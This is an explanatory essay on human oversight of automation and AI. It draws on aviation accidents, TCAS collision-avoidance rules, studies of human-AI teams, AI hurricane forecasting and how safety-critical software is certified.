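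The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. The stall warning had also become misleading. Its software did not use the wing's angle to the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the worst part of the stall and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose. The flight director also reappeared at times and prompted him to pull up. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

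The official French investigation concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. Their poor handling put the aircraft into the stall, and neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their attention may then have failed, because people under stress can stop hearing an alarm. But for most of the descent, their main problem was that they knew something was badly wrong and could not work out what.

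The Air France 447 investigators looked at about a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise, and the pilots kept control in every one. The crash is therefore a poor guide to how often pilots fail when an autopilot disconnects, though this record doesn't make the design acceptable.

### Asiana 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that marks the descent path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent mostly by eye. The captain flying the plane was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

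The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the captain selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet there, in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called "hold", in which it no longer moves the levers to control speed. HOLD appeared on the main display, but he still expected the autothrottle to stop the aircraft from getting too slow.

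At 500 feet, about half a minute before the crash, the aircraft was flying at the planned speed of 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it was descending too fast. None of the three pilots in the cockpit responded as the speed dropped by almost 20 knots over the next 300 feet. At about 200 feet they realised that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

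US investigators attributed the lack of monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The captain didn't know that his own action had stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed. This misunderstanding led to the lack of monitoring, since a pilot has less reason to watch the speed if he thinks a machine is controlling it. Poor handling had also left the aircraft too high, and the crew decided to climb away too late to recover.

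An earlier warning might well have saved Asiana 214, because the crew knew how to correct low speed once they noticed it. It would probably not have helped the crew of Air France 447, who already had more warnings than they could make sense of.

### When overriding the machine helps

In both accidents, people failed to act correctly when the automation stopped helping. A person can also do harm by interfering when the machine is right, and the balance between these two risks depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong.

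In a hypothetical example, a machine errs in 1 per cent of cases. The person overseeing it catches half of these errors and fixes 80 per cent of the ones caught. But the person also overrides 2 per cent of the machine's correct outputs, and 20 per cent of those replacements are wrong.

errors fixed = 1% × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40% of cases

errors added = 99% × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.396% of cases

All that oversight reduces the error rate only from 1 per cent to 0.996 per cent. If the machine gets better or worse while the person stays the same, the result changes completely:

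| Machine's error rate | Errors the person fixes | Errors the person adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.38% | 3.38% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.396% | 0.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.40% | 0.46% |

With the best machine, the person's overrides make errors more than four times as common, even though the person is no less competent than before. Correct outputs so outnumber wrong ones that needlessly overriding 2 per cent of them adds more errors than the person can fix.

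Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, though. In a million cases, the best machine makes 1,000 errors. The person fixes 400 of those and adds about 4,000. The oversight is still worthwhile if the errors the person fixes are each more than ten times as bad as the ones they add. This is often true in flying. Abandoning a good landing uses some fuel and takes about ten minutes, while continuing a bad one can kill everyone on board. A needless hurricane evacuation is much more expensive than a needlessly abandoned landing.

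Even when missed errors are very harmful, human oversight helps only if people keep catching them. If each missed error does 100 times as much harm as a bad override, fixing 400 errors prevents as much harm as 40,000 bad overrides would cause. But people tend to check less when a machine rarely fails. If they now catch only 5 per cent of its errors, they fix 40, which only just offsets the harm from the 4,000 bad overrides they make. An organisation that relies on human oversight because disasters are so harmful therefore needs to measure how many of the machine's errors its staff still catch.

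### Combining people and AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding people to an AI that was better than them made the result worse by 0.54, while adding AI improved the result by 0.46 when the people were better.

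This fits the override calculation, since people who are less accurate than a machine will often replace a good answer with a worse one. But most of the experiments used short tasks, such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews, and AI systems from before mid-2023. They also compared average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. An organisation may not know in advance whether the machine or the person will do better.

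A similar pattern appeared outside the laboratory in the 2025 hurricane season. Official forecasts were mostly less accurate than Google DeepMind's model on storm tracks, where the model was strongest, but mostly more accurate on intensity.

Later work suggests that training people to use AI doesn't remove automation bias. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and the others 85 per cent. The trial shows that doctors follow bad advice, but it can't show how much harm this does in practice, because real advice would not be wrong half the time.

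People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen a forecasting formula make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Weather forecasters seem to form their opinions of a new model slowly. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Mariana Cains, Christopher Wirz, Julie Demuth and colleagues interviewed US National Weather Service forecasters about experimental guidance for severe storms. The forecasters wanted to see how the guidance had performed in past cases, compare it with observations and learn where it fails. This is sensible, but we can't tell from interviews whether forecasters who trust a model for good reasons also override it at the right times. In the older temperature scores, forecasters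 improved on the guidance most clearly when they made large changes to it, so an office could reduce needless overrides by discouraging small adjustments.

### Aids to monitoring

One way to help is to show more clearly what the machine is doing. After Air France 447, the investigators recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the air, which would have given the crew a direct sign of the stall. On Asiana 214, the display already showed HOLD, but correct information helps only if the pilot looks at it and knows what it means. A display showing that nothing was controlling the aircraft's speed, and what speed it was about to reach, would have required less interpretation.

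Bainbridge saw limits to better displays. People won't keep watching a screen if the computer almost never fails, and a computer that can calculate the correct values can also sound an alarm when the real ones differ. She also speculated that people learn less about a system if a display makes everything easy to take in, but a pilot with seconds to act needs the clear display anyway.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends displaying a machine's confidence, as long as it is well calibrated. Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from multiple experiments and found no clear benefit from displaying confidence. Doing so could still help if it changed which cases people check.

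Take the machine with a 1 per cent error rate again. In 10,000 cases it makes 100 errors. It marks 500 cases as doubtful, and 60 of the errors are among them. If the person reviews only those 500, with the same abilities as before:

errors fixed = 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24

errors added = 440 × 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 2

The person now removes 22 errors on balance, compared with fewer than one if they reviewed all 10,000 cases. But nobody checks the 40 errors the machine made with confidence. These could include the worst errors, such as the unanimous but wrong forecasts of Hurricane Lee from a model trained without strong storms. Staff should also check a random sample of the confident cases and look closely at any that differ from the machine's training data.

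Varying the work may keep people more alert. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the job. In a later laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people caught more of the machine's failures after being given back the monitoring task for ten minutes. But in a real cockpit, changing who does what adds handovers, which are themselves a source of error. The Asiana captain lost track of the autothrottle during such a change.

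Another option is to make errors more common on purpose. Airport security adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener straight away if one was fake. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Deliberate faults would also be dangerous in flight. Forecasters could try the idea safely on archived weather, with a few altered forecasts mixed among real ones. The share they caught would also provide the number needed for the override calculation.

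A second machine can watch the first without getting bored. If it misses only a tenth of the first machine's errors, it would cut a 1 per cent error rate to 0.1 per cent, as long as someone or something then corrects the errors it finds. But if half of the errors come from a fault that affects both machines, it misses all of that half:

undetected errors = 0.5% + (0.5% × 0.1) = 0.55%

The three speed probes on Air France 447 were no protection against ice because they were all of the same type and could ice up together. A second machine is a useful check if it has different sensors, or at least works in a different way. For hurricane forecasts, a physics-based model is probably a better check on a learned model than another learned model.

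The second machine also has to warn people early enough to act, and not so often that they ignore it. The 777's low-speed alert worked on Asiana 214, but it sounded only about ten seconds before the crash. US investigators recommended developing an alert that accounts for the aircraft's height above the ground.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* also suggests considering when machines should monitor people instead, as the fighter jets' ground collision avoidance system already does. This arrangement keeps the pilot involved in flying. A similar safeguard for weather forecasts would be much harder to build, because nobody can measure a forecast's error until the weather arrives.

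## When the person and the machine disagree, who should decide?

A pilot or forecaster who notices that the machine has reached a different answer still has to choose which answer to act on. They could follow one of three general rules: the person always decides, the machine decides when there are only seconds to act, or whichever has the better record on that task decides.

The best argument for letting the person decide is that no designer can foresee every situation. On Qantas flight 72, the computers acted on false data and pushed a sound aircraft into a dive, and for a moment the captain could not stop them. Leaving the decision to a person also means somebody has to answer for it.

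The main argument for letting the machine decide in an emergency is that there may be no time to ask a person. A fighter's ground collision avoidance system acts with less than a second to spare, too late to consult the pilot. Machines can also coordinate, which matters when two aircraft have to avoid each other, because each crew needs to know which way the other will go.

Going by the better record has the advantage of relying on evidence, but a record is an average over past cases, and a disagreement is a sign that this case may be unusual. In the earlier override calculation, the machine was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the person doubted half of its errors and 2 per cent of its correct outputs. When the two disagree, the chance that the machine is right is therefore:

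(99% × 0.02) ÷ (99% × 0.02 + 1% × 0.5) ≈ 80%

When the two disagree, the machine is still more likely to be right, but by much less than its 99 per cent record suggests. The person should override it if following a wrong output would do more than about four times the harm of rejecting a right one, assuming the override works.

Schutte (2017), in *How to make the most of your human*, argues against giving each cockpit task to whichever does it better, the pilot or the machine. He says this wastes the pilot's abilities and can make the pilot's job harder. He would first define why the aircraft needs a pilot, then assign tasks to suit that role. This is good advice for designing a cockpit, but a crew with 30 seconds left to act needs a rule already in place for who decides.

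### How two aircraft avoid each other

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. A unit on each aircraft sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose replies include their altitude. From these it works out how far away they are, how fast they are approaching and how long remains:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots will reach each other in 40 seconds. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, alerts the crew to the other aircraft when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still likely to pass too close vertically, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb" or "descend". The TCAS units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that their instructions are opposite.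 The units can later tell the crews to climb or descend faster, or reverse the directions.

The usual instructed rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Two aircraft at the same height therefore separate vertically at 50 feet a second if both crews comply, and at 25 if one complies and the other stays level. If one crew descends when it should climb, both aircraft descend and the vertical gap between them may not grow.

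### Überlingen

This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. The backup line did not work either, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

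The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The Tupolev kept descending, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

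Either instruction would probably have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. German investigators found that each crew had followed its airline's training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control, while the Boeing's operator taught crews to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise.

Russia objected that the Tupolev's crew could not climb once the controller had warned them of traffic above. But the controller gave that warning 17 seconds after the TCAS instruction to climb, so it doesn't explain why the crew didn't climb at first.

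A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS. New international provisions that took effect in November 2003 told pilots to follow a resolution advisory and never to manoeuvre against it. According to OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, the exception is when something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

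Giving priority to TCAS is sensible because it coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know what TCAS instruction either crew has just heard. But a few pilots have still followed the controller. FlightGlobal reports that in June 2011 a business jet's crew created a high risk of collision with an Airbus A319 by descending on a controller's instruction despite a conflicting TCAS warning.

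### Do pilots follow TCAS?

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from busy European airspace and scored pilots' responses to 1,176 initial collision-avoidance instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. Under a strict method, pilots had followed 38 per cent correctly after eight seconds. Under a second method, which allowed for reaction time and gradual acceleration, the figure was 55 per cent. Another 31 per cent of responses were in the right direction but too weak. Pilots did worst on instructions to climb or descend, following no more than a third correctly under either method.

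Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) summarised an earlier edition of the study in *What's going on up there?* and reported that 34 per cent of responses were opposite to the instruction. The second method reduced that to 1 per cent. Many of the supposed opposite responses came from aircraft that were climbing or descending fast and had not yet levelled off. So pilots often respond slowly or weakly but, unlike the Tupolev's crew, they rarely do the opposite of what they are told.

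About two-thirds of the instructions were to level off. TCAS commonly gives this instruction when an aircraft climbs quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Some pilots may see it as unnecessary because they already plan to level off, which TCAS doesn't take into account. The researchers didn't study pilots' reasons, and they had too few close encounters to measure how not following instructions affected safety. In the close encounters with an instruction to descend, aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when crews followed it (only five cases) and 250 feet apart when they did not respond (only nine cases).

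### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus responded to Überlingen by connecting TCAS to the autopilot, as its *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) explains. If the autopilot is on, it flies the instructed climb or descent while the crew monitor it. If a pilot is flying by hand, the flight director shows the pilot what to do. Pilots can still override the autopilot, as Flight International noted when European regulators approved the system for the A380.

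Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, across more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of these events. This suggests that crews trust the system, but it is not evidence that the system prevents collisions. The number of events was also probably small. Drozdowski and Michalski found one instruction per 6,567 flight hours, and at that rate 130,000 eight-hour flights would produce only about 160 instructions.

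Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. That is weak evidence against the autopilot system, because most Airbus aircraft didn't have it switched on. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that even in September 2021 the system was active on only 31 per cent of the A320 family and 33 per cent of A330s.

The scoring may also have missed some of the benefit, because an autopilot working as designed could count as a weak response. The autopilot can take five seconds to begin a manoeuvre and then accelerate at 0.15 g. Starting from level flight, it would reach a vertical speed of about 870 feet a minute after eight seconds, but even the more lenient method required about 1,150 to count the instruction as followed.

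*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that automatic responses to these advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance when one aircraft had to climb through the other's altitude. Training also increased compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

Airbus has also found a way to prevent many disagreements. On newer aircraft, if TCAS detects traffic just before the aircraft levels off, the autopilot slows the climb or descent, which often makes the instruction to level off unnecessary.

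### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

Airbus and Boeing disagree about who should decide when a pilot asks for an extreme manoeuvre. When a fly-by-wire Airbus is working normally, its computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or stalling the aircraft, however hard the pilot moves the sidestick. A Boeing 777 resists the pilot but can be overridden. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome this with more force.

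The Airbus design allows a pilot to pull back fully to avoid a mountain without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. Supporters of Boeing's approach point to emergencies in which a pilot may need more than the computers allow. When China Airlines flight 006 fell out of control in 1985, the 747 reached about 5 g during the recovery, twice the Airbus limit. Its wings were bent, but it landed and everyone survived. An Airbus would probably not have rolled over, provided its computers had correct data.

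An aircraft's computers can sometimes override its pilots. In November 2014, two of the three sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 after it left Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back. They regained normal control by switching off one of the air data units, after advice from engineers on the ground.

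No good evidence shows that either approach is safer. Airbus's accident statistics put the 777 and 787 in the same generation as its own fly-by-wire aircraft, so that generation's low accident rate can't show which approach is safer. Fatal accidents are also too rare for a reliable comparison. If two equally safe designs had 12 fatal accidents between them, a given design would still have eight or more about one time in five by chance. Few of those accidents would depend on the limits, and the two makers' aircraft also differ in controls, displays, airlines and routes.

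### The 737 MAX

Boeing did not apply its usual principle consistently on the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the controls felt when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail (the stabiliser) to push the nose down if the wing's angle to the air became too steep.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each activation could last almost ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS.

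On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots had full authority to stop MCAS, and two switches between their seats would have disconnected the stabiliser's motor. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The stabiliser also stopped and started, unlike the continuous runaway that pilots practised, while false speed and stall warnings distracted them. The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and completed the flight with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Their written report left out important details, so the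 next crew did not benefit from their experience.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told crews to use the switches, but that advice did not save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the crew disconnected the motor. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but they couldn't turn the wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast, with its engines still at take-off power. The crew apparently reconnected the motor, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

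US investigators argued that the crew should have reduced power and fully corrected the stabiliser before disconnecting the motor. That would probably have helped, but the safeguard depended on two pilots doing several things in the right order while alarms were sounding, and on their being strong enough to turn the wheel if they didn't.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the United States allowed it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is safe because aircraft rarely need it. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots must train for MCAS faults in a simulator. These changes give pilots the knowledge, time and physical control they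 needed to use their authority.

### Who should decide a hurricane's track?

NHC specialists put their names to every hurricane forecast. Since 2026, some of the model blends they consult have included Google DeepMind's model. This makes agreement between models harder to interpret. If DeepMind's model has a weight of 40 per cent in a blend, and a forecaster averages that blend with DeepMind's own track, the model's total weight becomes 70 per cent:

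(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 100%) = 70%

The forecaster may think they are combining two opinions when most of the answer comes from one.

The NHC's Dan Brown told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the specialist "becomes more important than ever", partly because an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's present structure. This claim about accuracy fits the 2025 results for intensity 12 hours ahead, where the official forecast did better. But it is a weak reason to overrule the model's track forecast two or three days ahead, where the model did better even though specialists had the live data. The specialists' advantage could also disappear if future models use those data directly.

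Brown's other main argument is that specialists must choose between models that disagree. This is also an argument about accuracy, because a blend can choose between models automatically. In forecasting Atlantic storm tracks in 2025, the specialists mostly beat the NHC's main blend but not DeepMind's model. Specialists may still be worth having for the rare storm in which they have a specific reason to reject the leading model. The NHC could test this by recording the reason for each large departure from the model and scoring those cases separately.

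In the National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett argues that the public needs one coherent message. His argument is mostly about responsibility. A computer could also issue a single consistent track, so consistency alone doesn't require a person. But a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a hospital may need to ask how certain the forecast is and what would change it, and needs someone who is obliged to answer. Hogsett also says forecasters need to understand why a model produced its result, and that researchers are still working on this.

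These reasons support keeping a specialist in charge of the warning, but not letting the specialist change the track by instinct. The NHC could start each part of the forecast from the best-performing guidance and ask the specialist to explain any large change. For track, that would currently mean giving DeepMind's model a lot of weight. For rapid intensification, the specialists' record justifies giving them more freedom. A forecaster has hours to do this and can publish a range of outcomes, whereas a pilot has to either climb or descend.

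### What the law requires

International rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. US law also makes that pilot directly responsible for its operation, and allows them to break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. But there are agreed limits on how pilots should use this authority. US rules allow a pilot to depart from a controller's clearance to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and European rules require the pilot to follow it immediately unless that would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still makes the final decision, but needs a strong reason to reject a TCAS instruction.

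Final authority also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will do what the pilot commands. An Airbus pilot remains legally in command while the computers prevent a steeper bank, and the Lion Air captain was in command throughout his struggle with MCAS. Aircraft certification rules have to ensure that pilots can use the authority the law gives them.

Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act take effect, Article 14 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require the person's answer to prevail every time.

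Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also doesn't apply directly to most cockpit systems. Fixed-rule software such as MCAS would probably not count as AI under the Act, and the Act leaves certified aircraft to aviation law. But EU lawmakers must consider requirements like those in Article 14 when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Weather forecasting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a European weather service would not normally have to meet Article 14 just because it used a learned model.

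The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is outside the EU. US law makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for weather forecasts and storm warnings, but does not require a person to draw a hurricane's track. The NHC could legally let a model draw the track, and the government would still be responsible for the warning.

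## How reliable must the machine be, and how can anyone show that it is?

Before a regulator lets a machine act without a person's approval, it needs to know how often the machine will fail. The usual standard for the worst failures on an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a system for that long, so approval depends mostly on how engineers designed and checked it. Weather services can compare their forecasts with the real weather every day, but disasters are too rare for them to learn much this way about how well they forecast disasters.

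### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) groups failures by how much harm they do, and sets a lower limit for the more harmful ones:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate allowed, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
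| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA calls the last of these rates "extremely improbable", meaning that it does not expect the failure to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

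The figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways of failing catastrophically, and shared the limit equally:

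(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The standard applies to each type of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible types, each at the limit, could still have a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours. The newest generation of airliners does better, with about one fatal accident from all causes in 25 million flights, or one in 50 million hours if a flight averages two hours. But crews contributed to that record by dealing with failures, and the FAA does not treat its failure limits as targets for the accident rate.

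With narrow exceptions, the FAA also forbids any design in which the failure of a single part can destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

Safety assessments don't assign a probability to two important causes of accidents, crew error and software faults. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew error. The manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the response isn't too demanding, as Boeing did before the 737 MAX crashes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion requirement also excludes software faults. Much of an airliner's automation is software, so the best-known safety figure in aviation leaves out one of the main ways that automation can fail.

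### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that:

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the system would have to run for about three billion hours without failing. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 by IATA's count. At two hours each, that is about 77 million hours, so the world fleet would need 39 years. Every aircraft would have to carry the same system, unchanged, for all that time.

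Even a long service record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The Airbus A330 and its sister model had flown about 28 million hours before false sensor data put Qantas flight 72 into a dive. The day before that flight, the record could rule out only rates of such a failure above about one in 9 million hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

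They also asked whether engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, failures dropped from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent as researchers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that remain after long testing rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

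Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To give even odds that it will last a billion hours, they must already have seen it run for a billion. A person with good reasons to trust the design can accept a shorter test, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons.

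Computers have since made long tests much faster. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight at 1,000 times normal speed, they would cover three billion hours in less than two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has eased the statistical problem. But engineers have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each result was correct. For example, a simulator that leaves out cosmic radiation will never reveal a failure caused by it.

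Systems that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could in theory show in about 16 months that it meets the standard. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't help with testing them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all.

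### What engineers do instead

For complex systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined way of designing and checking that gets stricter as the possible harm increases. It is based on traceable requirements. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect in flight if its two altitude sources differ by more than 200 feet. Engineers link that requirement to the code that implements it and to tests with differences just below and just above 200 feet. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and remove or explain any code that serves none.

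In the most critical software, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an autopilot might disconnect only if the altitudes differ and the aircraft is in the air. Engineers must test it with both conditions true, then make each one false in turn and check that the autopilot stays on.

This process finds many mistakes but doesn't produce a failure rate, and software can meet every requirement even when one of them is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators demand a very low failure probability, find that nobody can prove it, and adopt "some other, insufficient method". In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

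They suggest treating a good process as evidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure of that, and that a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure once in a million hours:

expected failure rate = 1% × (1 in a million) = 1 in 100 million hours

That is far better than testing alone could show, but the engineers need a good reason for being 99 per cent sure. If a method has worked on all of n earlier projects, a simple estimate of its chance of working again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Twenty successes give about 95 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes on similar projects. It is also hard to say which projects are similar enough to count. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is enough like building a fly-by-wire system.

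The strongest argument for development assurance is the safety record of the aircraft that went through it. But that record accumulated after the approvals, and it mostly concerns software that changed gradually from one aircraft model to the next.

Engineers also assume that parts will fail, so they include backups. On the Airbus A320, two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) normally control pitch and roll. Three computers of another type, with different processors and software, can take over much of this work. Each computer has two halves that calculate the same command separately, and it shuts itself off if the results don't match.

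A backup is useful only if it still works when the crew need it. The FAA gives an example in which the main part fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed without anyone noticing. Together, these mean that the crew would lose both once in a billion hours. The manufacturer has to schedule checks often enough to keep the chance of an unnoticed backup failure no higher than 1 in 1,000.

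### Faults that redundant systems share

That multiplication works only if the two failures are unrelated. Take three computers that vote on each command, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. The system fails if any two fail together:

3 × (1 in 10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

But if a shared fault makes two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often as calculated. Butler and Finelli use almost the same figures to show that a year of testing would probably not reveal the problem.

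Engineers can do a lot to keep hardware failures separate, for example by putting computers in different places with different power supplies. The FAA's guidance lists many causes that could still affect several systems at once, including fire, leaking fluid, a shared sensor, and a mistake in the original requirements. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure.

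Software is a harder case because identical copies make the same mistake on the same input. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) argue in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that this makes software-based components particularly prone to failing together.

Having separate teams write the program helps less than one might expect. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers produced 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than chance would explain. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are difficult, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, two programs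 would fail together on one input in a million. The actual figure is:

1% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 10,000

Adding the second program cuts failures tenfold, when the assumption of independence promised a thousandfold cut.

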